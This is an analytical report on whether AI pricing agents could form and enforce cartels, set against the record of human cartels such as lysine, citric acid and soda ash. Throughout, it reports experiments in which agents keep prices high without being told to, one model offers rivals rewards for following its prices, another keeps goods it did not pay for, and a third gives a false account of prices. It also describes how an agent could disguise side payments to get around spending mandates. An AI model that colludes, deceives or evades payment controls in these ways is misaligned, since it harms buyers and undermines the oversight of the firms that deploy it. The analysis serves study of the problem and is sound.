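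Cao and Hu find that below a threshold level of fidelity, prices always become competitive in the long run. Above it, both competitive and collusive prices are stable, and the model's initial tendency determines which one emerges. With perfect fidelity, any initial tendency short of the extremes leads to full collusion. Once the model tends toward collusion, retraining it less often on larger batches of data makes collusion more likely to persist, because chance results are less likely to reverse that tendency.

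This result is theoretical and depends on the developer retraining the model on the outcomes of its own pricing advice. It does not apply directly to the language model experiments above, in which the models stayed fixed. However, a model that prices competitively when a firm first tests it could drift towards collusion over several rounds of retraining, and those experiments would miss this.

### Evidence from German petrol stations

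The closest evidence from outside the laboratory comes from German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. Assad and colleagues (2024), whose findings Lee summarises, studied local markets with two competing stations. Margins rose after both stations adopted the software, but not when only one did.

Margins rose only when both firms adopted the software, which suggests that the interaction between the programs mattered. If the software had helped only by estimating demand better, a single adopter should have gained too.

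The evidence from German petrol stations does not show that the pricing programs learned to collude by themselves. Firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works, so it can't be ruled out that a person programmed it to follow rivals' price increases. Stations also chose when to adopt the software, and pairs of stations that both adopted it may have differed from other pairs in ways that affected their margins. The software was not a language model. Silent collusion is also especially easy in the German petrol market, because there are few local sellers and prices are published.

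### Which markets allow agents to skip the agreement

Keeping prices high without talking is *shown unprompted* when two to four sellers use the same model and prices are visible. The models and prompts vary too much to call this a general property of language-model agents, and because o3-mini returned to competitive prices, it is unclear how long high prices last. Whether a threat of punishment sustains the high prices is a separate question.

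The grade for five or more sellers is *not shown*. Keppo and colleagues' five agents kept their prices above the competitive level, but those prices never settled. Anthropic's public-board game does not change the grade, because the matching prices there could have been competitive.

The grade stays the same when two sellers use different models, or when four sellers are divided between two suitable models. When four sellers each use a different model, stable high prices are possible but uncommon. All of Lee's agents used small models, so stronger ones might coordinate better or might be quicker to exploit a rival that keeps its price high.

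Hidden prices are probably the largest obstacle to silent collusion. In Keppo and colleagues' main experiment, keeping one of two agents from seeing its rival's past prices removed most of the price increase, though it removed much less with GPT-5-mini. The experiments did not test markets where no agent can see its rivals' past prices, which is the kind of market the lysine producers sold in, so silent collusion between language-model agents is *not shown* there.

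## Checking whether members comply

The lysine producers could see their own sales but not their rivals' discounts. Sellers in that position have to rely on indirect evidence, which often arrives late, to judge whether their rivals are keeping to an agreement.

### What a delay costs

In the two-seller example, a seller that undercuts the other earns 100 for only one period, because the other then notices and prices at cost for ever. Suppose instead that the cheating goes unnoticed for T periods. It is then worth

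100 + 100δ + … + 100δ^(T−1) = 100(1−δ^T)/(1−δ).

Keeping to the high price is still worth 50/(1−δ). Cooperation pays if 100(1−δ^T) is at most 50, so δ^T must be at least 1/2. If a period is a month and cheating goes unnoticed for a year, T is 12 and the discount factor δ must be at least 0.944.

Two sellers can meet that condition easily, since a monthly discount factor of 0.944 corresponds to an interest rate of 100% a year. Slow detection is a greater threat to cartels with more sellers. With n equal sellers, δ^T must be at least 1−1/n. If cheating takes a year to detect, three sellers can collude at interest rates up to 50% a year, but ten can do so only at rates up to 11%. Many companies expect about that return on their money, so a cartel of ten would be close to collapse. If the ten could detect cheating within a month, they could collude at rates up to 11% a month.

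The formula exaggerates how much a secret cheat can take, because a seller that lost every customer would notice at once. A careful cheat gives discounts to only a few customers, so its rivals immediately see a small fall in sales but can't tell whether cheating or a weak month caused it.

### Price wars without cheating

In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter showed that this uncertainty can force a cartel into price wars even when every member is honest. In their model, firms cannot observe one another's output or prices, or infer them with certainty from public information. Levenstein and Suslow contrast this with an earlier model by James Friedman, in which firms see any cheating at once, so the threat of a price war deters it and the war never happens.

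In a simplified version with two sellers, suppose that customers buy nothing from anybody in one period out of ten. A seller with no sales can't tell whether there were no customers or its rival secretly undercut it. If the sellers never responded to a period without sales, undercutting would carry no penalty and both would do it. They therefore need to start a price war whenever one of them sells nothing.

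The war has to last long enough to make cheating unprofitable. Let V be the value of cooperating, W the number of periods a war lasts, and 0.9 the discount factor. Then

V = 0.9 × (50 + 0.9V) + 0.1 × 0.9^(W+1) × V,

while cheating once is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.9^(W+1) × V. With a war of one period, cooperating is worth about 413 and cheating about 424, so the sellers would cheat. With a war of two periods, cooperating is worth 384 and cheating 370, so they stay honest.

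On average, the sellers then cooperate for ten periods and fight a price war for two. They lose about 15% of what the cartel would be worth if they could see each other's prices. Each knows that the other has not cheated, because the threat of a price war deters cheating, but they have to fight anyway or the threat would no longer deter it.

A cartel can avoid these wars by finding out why sales fell, and Levenstein and Suslow think this is why cartels put so much work into monitoring. They also discuss Olivier Compte's result that more frequent information can make collusion harder, because a cheating member can see sooner how its actions are affecting the market and fine-tune its cheating. Levenstein and Suslow found no cartel that worried about this. When Hoechst sold more sorbates in 1981 than its partners thought it should, the partners brought forward their next meeting instead of cutting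 their prices.

### How human cartels checked

Most cartels exchanged sales figures systematically and discussed prices by telephone or at meetings. The vitamin producers built their system around an annual "budget", which set each producer's quota for every region and country. According to Harrington, documents from the German producer BASF include charts comparing each company's sales with its budget. In the cartel for vitamins A and E, managers exchanged monthly sales figures for each national market and spoke by telephone every week. The producers of graphite electrodes, which steelmakers use in furnaces, had been updating their figures at each meeting. In February 1995 the German company SGL proposed a "Central Monitoring System", and the cartel chose the Japanese producer Tokai to collect the data.

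Two cartels calculated only the size of the whole market. At meetings of the isostatic graphite cartel, members passed around a calculator and each member added its own sales, so they learned the total but not one another's figures. Four plasterboard producers reported their sales every quarter to an independent consultant, who sent back the total. Harrington finds it unclear why these companies wanted privacy and how well they could enforce an agreement without knowing one another's shares.

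Green and Porter's argument suggests that the total was useful by itself. If a company's sales and the whole market both shrink by 10%, its share has not changed and it has no reason to suspect anyone. If its share falls, another company has sold more than planned. With more than two sellers, the total does not show which one did so, but it prevents price wars over weak demand.

The total is accurate only if members report accurate figures. The plasterboard producer Gyproc said one of its senior people realised that competitors were giving the consultant figures that were too low. This made the market look smaller than it was, so honest companies overestimated their own shares. Even Ajinomoto, which compiled the monthly lysine tables, hid some of its sales, according to a 1994 memo that Harrington quotes.

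In the sorbates cartel, Japan's export statistics exposed false sales figures. Hoechst had access to the statistics, and the exports exceeded the sales that the Japanese producers reported. The members called the difference "grey material". The Japanese companies couldn't check Hoechst's figures in the same way because they couldn't get the equivalent German statistics.

Other cartels relied on audits. An employee of one carbonless paper producer doubted a competitor's figures and got permission to inspect the sales records at the competitor's premises. Danish producers of district heating pipes had auditors certify their annual sales and exchanged the certificates.

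Cartels that divide up customers need less checking, because a member will usually know when one of its own customers buys elsewhere. Suppliers of industrial gas could see who served a customer, because the cylinders in the customer's yard carried the supplier's name.

For 11 cartels, Harrington reports both how often they monitored compliance and how often they allocated quotas, territories or customers. Eight of them monitored more often than they allocated.

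| Cartel | Allocation | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Choline chloride | Twice a year | Every 2–3 weeks |
| Citric acid | Twice a year | Monthly |
| Copper plumbing tubes | Once a year | Every 1–2 months |
| Graphite electrodes | 1–2 times a year | 2–3 times a year |
| Sorbates | Twice a year | Twice a year |
| Vitamins A and E | 2–3 times a year | Weekly and quarterly |
| Zinc phosphate | Quarterly | Monthly |

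Frequent checks caught cheating and also let members correct their own sales in time. Several cartels settled their accounts only once a year, so a member that saw in June that it was above quota could sell less for the rest of the year.

Software was already doing part of this work in the 1990s, when sales managers in the district heating pipes cartel met every two or three weeks to share out contracts. For each contract they chose a "favourite" to win, which told the others what it would bid so that they could bid higher. A computer program monitored all the bids to make sure that everyone complied. The program only had to compare numbers. People had formed the cartel, chosen the winners and agreed to submit their bids to the check.

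### Data firms that collected rivals' figures

In two recent American cases, competitors sent private information to an outside company that analysed it for them. In one, Agri Stats collected data on prices, output and costs from meat processors. According to the Justice Department, which sued it, Agri Stats took the data directly from the processors' accounting systems, standardised it and shared it with them in detailed reports and at meetings. It did not sell this information to restaurants, supermarkets or other buyers of meat.

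Collecting data this way addresses a problem that the lysine producers never solved, because falsifying a company's accounts is much harder than giving a low figure over the telephone. In its statement on the case, the government expressed concern that processors could use the reports to "effectively monitor output decisions by their competitors" (quoted in MLex, *US DOJ submits competitive impact statement for Agri Stats settlement*, 2026).

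The Justice Department and Agri Stats proposed a settlement in May 2026, which needs a court's approval. Agri Stats would stop distributing sales reports and private prices, and would stop reporting production or costs for individual companies or plants. Its information would have to be at least 45 days old on average, according to the Federal Register notice *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), and a monitoring trustee would check that it complied. The American Economic Liberties Project, a campaign group, called the settlement "a slap on the wrist" in *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* (2026).

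The detection formula suggests that the 45-day rule would do little by itself. At an interest rate of 10% a year, δ^T for a 45-day delay is about 0.988, which is high enough for up to 85 equal sellers to collude. The ban on company-level data matters more because it makes it harder to identify which seller cheated. But the plasterboard producers thought even an industry total was useful, and the announced terms do not forbid industry totals for production.

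Private lawsuits against Agri Stats have also ended without a ruling that it broke the law. PYMNTS's *Turkey Buyers Secure Final Approval of $90M Price-Fixing Settlements* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 a federal judge in Illinois gave final approval to settlements of about $90 million that turkey buyers reached with six producers and Agri Stats. Other turkey buyers are still suing. Law360's *Tyson Must Face Turkey Buyers' Claims In Price-Fixing Suit* reports that a judge let them take some claims against Tyson and another company to trial and ruled in favour of other defendants.

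RealPage's software went further than reporting data by combining confidential data from competing landlords and using it to recommend a rent to each of them. In an Associated Press article on RealPage's settlement with the government, Rico (2025) describes landlords using the software to "quietly track each other's moves" and push up rents.

The settlement also covers work done by RealPage's staff. According to the Justice Department's statement, it limits what the company's pricing advisers may pass on and bans the company from phoning or emailing landlords to gather private data for its recommendations. RealPage may not host discussions between landlords about pricing strategy either. Real Estate News's *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025) says that RealPage must stop training its software on data from active leases and may not use geographic models narrower than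 a state.

A federal judge in North Carolina approved that settlement in 2026. WSOC-TV reports that RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing and that the state's own case continues. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states rejects RealPage's argument that the federal settlement ends their claims. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that another federal court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters. The companies that settled with the renters deny wrongdoing, and that court did not decide who was right.

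If the allegations are true, both cases were aided collusion, like the Atlantic City hotel case, because people signed the contracts and supplied the data. An AI agent whose employer subscribes to such a service would start with much better information than the lysine producers had. Without a subscription, the agent would have to persuade its rivals to share their figures and then decide whether to believe them.

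### What agents can work out for themselves

Public prices are the easiest to check. An agent can read a competitor's price list every minute and compare it with the agreed price, much as the pipe cartel's program did with bids. Noticing a public price cut is *shown unprompted*. In Anthropic's pricing game, agents matched one another's prices to the penny using a public board, so they must have been watching it. In Vending-Bench Arena, Opus 5 also noticed that Sol had undercut it by one cent, although the collapse of its own water sales made this easy to notice.

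A secret discount is harder to detect because the other sellers have to infer it from their own sales. Suppose that a rival cheats in one month out of twenty, and that cheating reduces a seller's sales by a fifth four times out of five. Weak demand causes the same fall in one out of ten months without cheating. In 1,000 months, cheating will cause 40 falls (four-fifths of 50 months) and weak demand will cause 95 (a tenth of 950 months). Cheating therefore causes only 40 of the 135 falls, or about 30%.

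A capable language model can do this calculation, but even a perfect calculation does not improve the evidence. An agent that started a price war after every such fall would be wrong 70% of the time, while one that never reacted would leave every cheat unpunished. Language-model agents that experimenters instructed to punish cheats have raised false alarms. Information such as total sales, which human cartels went to great trouble to collect, would help.

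The ability to detect secret discounts is therefore *not shown*. In the closest experiment, Keppo and colleagues hid a rival's past prices from one of two agents. Prices ended lower, which is evidence that poor information weakens collusion between language-model agents, as Green and Porter's theory would suggest. But they did not test whether the agent could recognise a hidden price cut from its own sales.

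Agents could also ask customers what rivals are charging, as the sorbates producers did through their dealers. But customers have a reason to lie, and so do AI agents that buy for them. For example, Opus 5.5 gave a false account of its old distributor's prices, and a cartel member that believed it would have concluded that the distributor was cheating.

Faster checking might also help a member that cheats. Compte's concern mattered little in practice to people who exchanged figures once a month, but an agent that sees its sales every hour can try a small discount, wait for a reaction, and then try a slightly larger discount. It could soon learn how much cheating its rivals fail to notice. The rivals would also see their own sales hourly, so it is unclear which side would gain more.

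### Whether agents notice a lie

If agents report their sales to one another, they need to recognise false reports. Anthropic tested a related ability in August 2026. An agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a situation it could not observe. It depended on reports from four scouts, which were scripts, not AI models. Each scout reported on part of the situation. Three were truthful, and the fourth lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict what an honest scout had said. Nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable.

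Anthropic compared each model with two simple rules, one that averaged all the reports regardless of contradictions and one that ignored a scout as soon as two others had contradicted it. Newer Claude models came closer than older ones to the accuracy of perfect lie detection. In the routing task, accuracy fell as the bad scout lied more often, but Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85% while the Sonnet models, which are smaller, dropped to 62%. Anthropic concludes that all the models understand in the abstract that sources have their own interests, but are not disposed to act on this without prompting.

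Noticing a liar when reports overlap is therefore *shown unprompted*, though only the strongest model did it well. The test was harder than a cartel's problem in that a cartel member already knows its rivals have a reason to lie. More importantly, though, the test was easier because its reports overlapped. Each cartel member reports its own sales, which nobody else sees, so there is usually no second report to contradict a false one.

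Sometimes the evidence of cheating is spread across the group. One member may have heard about a discount from a customer, while another has lost an order that it can't explain. Anthropic tested groups of four agents on problems of this kind, in which the facts that everyone knew favoured the wrong choice and individual members held the decisive facts. The agents discussed the problem and then voted between two options. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right, so the groups' errors came from how they shared and used information.

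These problems involved tasks such as hiring and buying property, and the group members wanted the same outcome. In a cartel, the cheat would join the discussion to mislead the other members. Pooling evidence is *shown unprompted* for cooperative groups of the strongest model, but *not shown* for a group that includes a cheat.

Recognising a false sales report that no other report contradicts is also *not shown*. Agents could exchange their figures every hour at almost no cost, and software can add up private numbers without revealing them, as the isostatic graphite producers tried to do with their calculator, but neither method ensures that the numbers are true. Hoechst caught the Japanese producers because a government agency had counted their exports, and an agent would probably need a similar independent source. Finding one should be easier for an agent that can search public records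 all day, provided that a port or some other independent body records its rivals' goods.

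## Side payments and compensation

Even a cartel with accurate sales figures will find that its members' sales don't match their quotas. Members that sold less than their quota are then tempted to cut their prices. Many cartels tried to prevent this by having members that sold more than their quota pay those that sold less.

### Why honest members owe one another money

Luck can produce large imbalances in sales in a market with few customers. Suppose two sellers charge the same price and each of ten customers picks one at random each period. In about a third of periods, one seller or the other will get at least seven customers.

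Sellers also have a reason to pay each other when their costs differ. Suppose the agreed price is 90, and a unit costs one seller 50 to make and the other 70. If they serve five customers each, the first earns 200 and the second 100. If the low-cost seller served all ten, their joint earnings would rise from 300 to 400, but the other seller would earn nothing and would soon undercut the agreed price. If the low-cost seller pays it 150 to stay out, they earn 250 and 150, so each gains 50.

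Members can also compensate each other with future sales. *Optimal Collusion with Private Information* (Athey and Bagwell, 2001) models a cartel whose members' costs change unpredictably from one period to the next. In the most profitable arrangements, a member with high costs gives up sales now and can expect a larger share of sales later.

### The 7,000 tonnes Haarmann & Reimer owed

The best-documented dispute over compensation arose in a citric acid cartel that five producers ran from 1991 to 1995. They set quotas as market shares, based on each company's average sales over the previous three years. Haarmann & Reimer, a subsidiary of Bayer, had the largest quota at 32%, and ADM had 26.3%. A member that exceeded its quota in one year had to buy citric acid the next year from members that had fallen short.

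ADM had just entered the market by buying another company's plants. When the members met in Brussels in November 1991, ADM was far below its quota and Haarmann & Reimer was above its own by a similar amount. The members calculated that Haarmann & Reimer would need to buy 7,000 tonnes from ADM.

Haarmann & Reimer was reluctant to provide compensation. The cartel's chairman, the head of vitamin marketing at the Swiss company Hoffmann-La Roche, told the company that compensation was an essential part of the agreement and that refusing would destroy the trust the cartel needed. He then left the two companies to work out a solution, which they discussed at a separate meeting.

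It is less certain that Haarmann & Reimer bought the full amount. Harrington writes that the company eventually compensated ADM, but Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, say only that the purchase seemed to have taken place. A Haarmann & Reimer executive claimed that compensation never exceeded 2% of the company's global sales. If the executive meant sales of citric acid, 7,000 tonnes would imply sales of at least 350,000 tonnes, about 45% of the trade association's estimate of the 1996 world market in the European Commission's *Citric acid* (2002). Either the executive was counting other products too, or the company bought less than 7,000 tonnes.

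At the average price that Haarmann & Reimer gave the Commission, 7,000 tonnes would have cost nearly €9 million. But the buyer would have received the acid, which it could have sold to customers while making less of its own. A buy-back therefore takes away little more than the profit on the extra sales, and Harrington doubts that this is much of a punishment. Members of the organic peroxides cartel agreed on a buy-back price that would cover the seller's lost profit.

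The citric acid producers tried to avoid buy-backs by using their monthly sales figures to correct imbalances before the end of the year. Harrington suggests they did so because members may have doubted that a debtor would pay, and because large, regular purchases between competitors might have looked suspicious.

### Guarantees, quota cuts and a shared customer

In the German market for soda ash, a raw material for glass, only the larger company promised compensation. Solvay, a Belgian company, had more than half of the market, and its rival CFK had about 15%. After CFK cut its prices to win back customers, Solvay guaranteed it annual sales of 179,000 tonnes, according to the European Commission's *Soda-ash — Solvay, CFK* (1991). If CFK sold less, Solvay would buy the difference.

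The formula was simple, but the two companies had not planned for growth, and they disagreed about whether it guaranteed CFK a volume or a share of the market. German demand rose by 8.3% in 1988, and CFK asked for its guarantee to rise by the same proportion, to 194,000 tonnes, and for the increase to apply retroactively to 1988. After adjustments, that left 8,500 tonnes for Solvay to buy. Solvay offered to buy 4,000 tonnes and proposed a guarantee of 190,000 tonnes for 1989, but it bought the full 8,500 in the first half of 1989.

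The Commission relied on documents from Solvay's German subsidiary, and both companies denied any agreement. *Solvay should have rights of access to file and to be heard* (Agence Europe, 2011) reports that the EU's Court of Justice annulled a later decision fining Solvay over the soda ash cartel because the Commission had not let Solvay see the file or be heard. The court did not find that the Commission had misread the documents.

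Other cartels compensated members by adjusting quotas or allocating customers instead of buying from them. In the cartel for sodium gluconate, an industrial cleaning chemical, a company that exceeded its quota got a smaller one the following year. The producers of zinc phosphate, which goes into anti-rust paint, took turns supplying Teknos, their largest customer. When the French producer SNCZ seemed to have sold less than its share, the others let it supply Teknos for six months.

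Cartels did not always keep their compensation rules. In 1981 the Japanese sorbates producer Daicel made its rival Chisso buy 60 to 70 tonnes because Chisso had exceeded its quota. The Japanese producers then dropped the rule at Chisso's request.

### Why the threat of a price war was not enough

In the standard theory of collusion, a cartel needs punishment but not compensation. Harrington, however, found compensation in cartels for eight kinds of product. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) offer an explanation in *Collusion under monitoring of sales*. In their model, sellers can see one another's sales but not their prices, total demand does not depend on price, and a small price cut wins only a few customers. They prove that the threat of a price war, which would hurt all members equally, cannot keep prices above the competitive level under these conditions, however patient the sellers are.

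In the ten-customer market, a seller can gain from a small secret price cut while barely raising the risk of a price war. Suppose that each unit costs 50 to make, competition would bring the price to 60, and two sellers have agreed on 90. They cannot see each other's prices, so they start a price war whenever either of them gets seven or more customers. One seller then secretly cuts its price slightly, which raises the chance that each customer chooses it from 50% to 51%. Its own chance of getting seven or more customers rises from 17.2% to 18.9%, but its rival's chance falls from 17.2% to 15.6%. The total risk of a price war therefore rises only from 34.4% to 34.5%.

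With an even smaller cut, the added risk shrinks faster than the gain, so some cut is always profitable. This holds at any price above 60, so the agreement breaks down.

Payments solve this problem because they treat sellers with high sales differently from sellers with low sales. Suppose each seller pays the other 15 for every unit it sells. Taking a customer from the rival then costs a seller 30, because it pays 15 and loses the 15 the rival would have paid. It therefore sets its price as if each unit cost 80 to make instead of 50. Sellers who would otherwise charge 60, which is 10 above cost, now charge 90, and neither has to know the other's price. The payments stay within the cartel, so on average they cancel out.

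At a lysine meeting in 1994, Terrance Wilson of ADM said the company would keep to the agreed price if it could be sure of selling its 67,000 tonnes. In that case, he said, "I frankly don't care what you sell it for".

The price war is still necessary as a threat against members who refuse to pay. In the worst case, one seller gets all ten customers and owes 150. The cartel raises each seller's profit by an average of 150 per period (five units at 30 extra each), and a seller that refuses to pay loses this from the next period on. Paying is therefore worthwhile if

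150δ/(1−δ) ≥ 150,

which means that the discount factor δ must be at least 1/2. With n equal sellers, the same steps give 1−1/n, the same threshold as for collusion with visible prices. For five sellers who settle once a year, like the citric acid producers, that allows interest rates of up to 25% a year.

The proof does not cover every market. In the simplest pricing example, a seller that undercuts by a penny takes every customer. Its sales expose it at once, so the threat of a price war can be enough to deter undercutting. Harrington and Skrzypacz think their assumptions fit citric acid, lysine and vitamins, which make up a tiny part of buyers' costs.

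In their 2011 paper, members can also hide their sales. A member can then save 15 by leaving one unit out of its report. The cartel can discourage this by becoming more likely to break up when total reported sales are low, but it will then sometimes break up when demand is weak and everyone has told the truth. This works only if demand is fairly steady. If every level of demand in a range is equally likely, the highest must be less than three times the lowest for three sellers, and less than twice the lowest for four. *Collusion Enforcement with Private Information and Private Monitoring* (Chan and Zhang, 2012) describes another mechanism, which works even when members cannot see one another's costs.

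AI agents have not shown that they can recognise a false sales report that no other report contradicts. In the 2011 model they would not need to, because they only have to react to total reported sales.

There is little direct evidence that real cartels reasoned this way, and Harrington and Skrzypacz acknowledge that members rarely discussed what would make the cartel collapse. The International Steel Agreement of 1926 was a written contract that charged each country $4 for every ton above its quota and paid $2 for every ton below, but even it had no provision for a country refusing to pay.

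### The stamp dealers' ring

In the 1990s, eleven stamp dealers formed a buyers' cartel, agreeing not to bid against one another at auctions in New York. The economist John Asker studied the ring's records in a 2010 paper. Before each auction, the dealers sent secret bids for the stamps they wanted to an agent who worked for them. The highest bidder won the right to buy the stamp for the ring, and compensated other dealers who had bid more than the stamp sold for at auction.

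Suppose a stamp is worth 100 to one dealer and 80 to another, and nobody outside the ring would pay more than 40. If the two dealers compete, the first pays 80 and gains 20, and the second gains nothing. If only the first bids at the auction, it pays 40, which saves the ring 40. The ring's rule gave the second dealer half of the difference between its own bid within the ring and the auction price, which is 20 here. After making that payment, the first dealer gains 40, so each dealer is 20 better off than if they had competed, at the seller's expense.

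The rule also rewarded dealers for exaggerating. If the second dealer says that the stamp is worth 90 to it, its payment rises from 20 to 25. If it says 110, it wins the stamp, pays 40 for it and owes the first dealer 30. It gains only 10, because it has spent 70 on a stamp worth 80 to it. Asker found that the dealers did bid more than the stamps were worth to them. As a result, the ring sometimes bought stamps that outsiders valued more highly.

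### Whether AI agents could compensate one another

Working out what a member owes should be the easiest part for an AI agent, since any current model can do the arithmetic. If a member has a 32% quota and the cartel sells 400,000 tonnes, its quota is 128,000 tonnes, and if it sells 135,000 it owes 7,000. It is harder to decide what the rule means when the market changes, the kind of question that divided Solvay and CFK. Agents have not shown that they can settle such questions, because the pricing experiments gave them no quotas to interpret.

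Agents can bargain over money. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. Each agent had a $100 budget and worked from a short interview with the employee it represented. The agents posted listings, made counteroffers and closed deals without asking anyone for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods.

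Across four versions of the market, agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 got better terms than agents running on the smaller, weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, they sold the same item for $2.68 more and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences were large, since half of all items sold for $12 or less. Yet the employees rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair. A cartel firm with a weaker agent might therefore accept too little compensation without noticing, and its discontent would then threaten its rivals less than theory predicts.

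The agents in Project Deal were instructed to trade, so the project shows only that agents can bargain when told to. It did not test whether the agents would have paid, because Anthropic settled the accounts with gift cards and the owners handed over the goods in person.

In Vending-Bench Arena, Opus 5 offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its high retail prices. Offering a reward for compliance is therefore *shown unprompted*, though only by one model in one set of games. This differs from compensation because the discounts did not depend on a competitor having lost sales.

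An agent needs a way to pay, and companies have been building payment tools for agents since 2025. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched a standard called x402 that lets a program pay a website in digital currency. Google's Agent Payments Protocol has users sign digital mandates that set out what an agent may buy. A mandate to buy stock would not cover a gift to a competitor. A firm can also cap its agent's spending or require a person to approve large payments.

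Agents could get around some of these limits with the citric acid producers' method, because a buy-back is a purchase. An agent with permission to order stock from any supplier could order it from a rival and overpay slightly. For many agents, the lack of a dedicated payment tool may therefore matter little.

The hardest part is probably paying when the payer would rather keep the money. Haarmann & Reimer hesitated even though it expected to deal with the same four companies for years, and it changed its mind only after pressure from the chairman. AI agents have been less reliable. In Vending-Bench Arena, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and in an earlier set of games three models broke 14 agreements between them. No agent in these games compensated a seller that had fallen short of its share, so this step is *not shown*.

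Some evidence from settings other than pricing suggests that agents can learn to make side payments. In 2020 the computer scientist Jiachen Yang and colleagues trained agents that could give each other rewards out of their own scores. In one game, an agent could leave a room and earn 10 points only if another agent lost 1 point by pulling a lever. Agents learned to reward others for pulling it. But Yang and colleagues had designed them to work out how a reward would change the other agent's learning, so this result counts as *shown only when specially trained*. The agents also had no quotas to keep to or past debts to settle.

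Software could remove the temptation to default by holding a deposit from each member and paying it out automatically according to reported sales. In the ten-customer example, a deposit of 150 from each seller would cover the largest possible debt. The program would still depend on honest sales figures, and it would leave a precise record of the cartel's terms.

Agents may also avoid debts better than people could, because a pricing agent that is ahead of its quota can raise its price slightly the same day and lower it again once its rivals have caught up. It would need to know the quotas and everyone's sales, but it would not have to pay anybody. Some sellers in Mazur's auctions proposed a simpler arrangement of taking turns, in which the seller that gives up one sale gets the next.

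Finally, a payment needs an innocent explanation. Purchases between competitors were normal in the markets for citric acid and lysine, so they did not arouse suspicion. Solvay told the Commission that it had calculated CFK's tonnage on its own because it was thinking of buying the company and wanted to keep it in business. The Commission found this "entirely unbelievable", partly because Solvay's documents referred to demands from CFK and offers in return. Agents have not shown that they can disguise compensation, and two online shops that suddenly started buying from each other would be conspicuous. An agent that compensated a rival by quoting a high price for the next order would be much harder to spot.

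## Punishing members who cheat

Compensation corrects unintentional imbalances, but it does not stop a member that undercuts the others on purpose or refuses to pay what it owes. The cartel has to make that member worse off, or at least convince it that this will happen. An endless price war would also ruin the punishers, so real cartels looked for punishments that did less harm to the members imposing them.

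### What cartels threatened and what they did

Besides buy-backs and quota cuts, the only response to cheating that Harrington found in the European Commission's decisions was aggressive pricing. Members mostly discussed price wars or threatened one another with them, and Harrington writes that price data would be needed to tell whether they ever carried out the threats. The decisions therefore contain better evidence of compensation than of punishment, although the standard theory relies on punishment alone.

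In the European carbonless paper cartel, the largest producer, Arjo Wiggins Appleton (AWA), threatened rivals that did not follow its price increases, much as ADM threatened Sewon that it would sell cheap lysine in Korea. According to Harrington, cartels typically aimed such threats at the offender's markets and customers. Targeting the offender costs far less than a general price war. A supplier that sells 1,000 units and cuts its price by 5 on all of them gives up 5,000. If it offers the lower price only to the offender's customers, it gives up nothing on its existing sales, as long as its own customers don't hear about it.

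The suppliers of industrial gases had the information to retaliate in this way. The larger ones kept a list for each competitor of the customers they had lost to it and won from it, and the price concessions its offers had forced them to make. A supplier could use these lists to tell which competitor had wronged it, how badly, and which customers to go after in return.

A complaint was enough to settle other disputes. The graphite electrode producers had agreed on a surcharge for each large size, including 10% for 28-inch electrodes and 40% for 30-inch ones. The Japanese producer Showa Denko then introduced a 28.75-inch electrode at the 28-inch price. The market leaders, SGL and UCAR, told it to charge the 30-inch price or stop selling the product, and Showa Denko stopped selling it. In the sorbates cartel, when the price to an important customer fell below the target, the producers sometimes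 telephoned each other to bring the price closer to the target in that customer's next large contract.

The shortage of documented punishments could mean that the threats worked and nobody had to carry them out, or that they were bluffs. The records aren't enough to tell which, partly because a price war shows up in prices rather than in minutes and memos of what members said.

### Price wars on the railways

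Better price data exist for the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of the railways that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast in the early 1880s. The committee gave each railway a share of the traffic and collected weekly figures on what each had carried. The United States had no federal law against cartels yet, and the committee operated openly, so economists can study its prices and shipments week by week.

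In a 1983 paper, Robert Porter tested whether changes in demand and costs alone could explain the movement of railway freight rates from 1880 to 1886. He rejected that explanation and concluded that the railways had switched between periods of cooperation and price war. Glenn Ellison re-examined the data in 1994 and found broad support for Green and Porter's theory that price wars can occur without cheating. He also looked for signs that some railways had secretly cut their rates.

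The cartel survived the price wars, and rates recovered as the railways resumed cooperating. The railways could therefore both fight price wars that cost all of them money and stop fighting them, two abilities that are hard to combine.

### A test for punishment

Since high prices alone don't show whether a seller would punish a cheat, Tran and Yu built their test around making somebody cheat.

Suppose two agents both charge 1.81. The experimenters copy the whole market, including each agent's notes and record of past prices. In the copy, they force one agent to charge 1.63, a 10% cut, for one period, and then let both versions continue. Language models' outputs are partly random, so both versions use the same random draws wherever the software allows it. Any later difference between the versions should then come from the cut.

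The next step is to measure how much of the price cut the rival matches. If it charges 1.63 in the copy and still charges 1.81 in the original, it has matched the full cut, which counts as a response of 1. Some response is ordinary competition, because a seller that cares only about current profit also lowers its price when a competitor does. In this market, that seller would lower its price by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 of the cut, so only a larger response is evidence of punishment.

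Finally, the experimenters add up the cheating agent's discounted profit over the next several periods and compare it with what the same agent earned in the original run. Enforcement requires both a stronger response than ordinary competition would produce and a price cut that does not increase the agent's profit.

Tran and Yu checked the test on agents they knew would punish. They told agents running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to hold the monopoly price and answer any price cut with one period at the competitive price. The response was 1.72, and the cut lost money. They also told versions of several agents to care only about the current period. These agents have no reason to punish, so their behaviour shows what the test measures when no strategy is involved.

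### Q-learning agents punish more than cheating

Q-learning agents passed this test in the pricing market. One period after one agent cut its price, its rival had lowered its own by 1.3 times as much, and the first agent's cut lost money. This agrees with Calvano and colleagues' findings.

The agents also punished price increases. When the experimenters forced one agent to raise its price for a period, the other cut its own price by 1.26 times the increase. The agents had apparently learned to react to any departure from their usual prices, up or down. Unlike these agents, a human cartel would welcome a member that tried to lead prices upwards.

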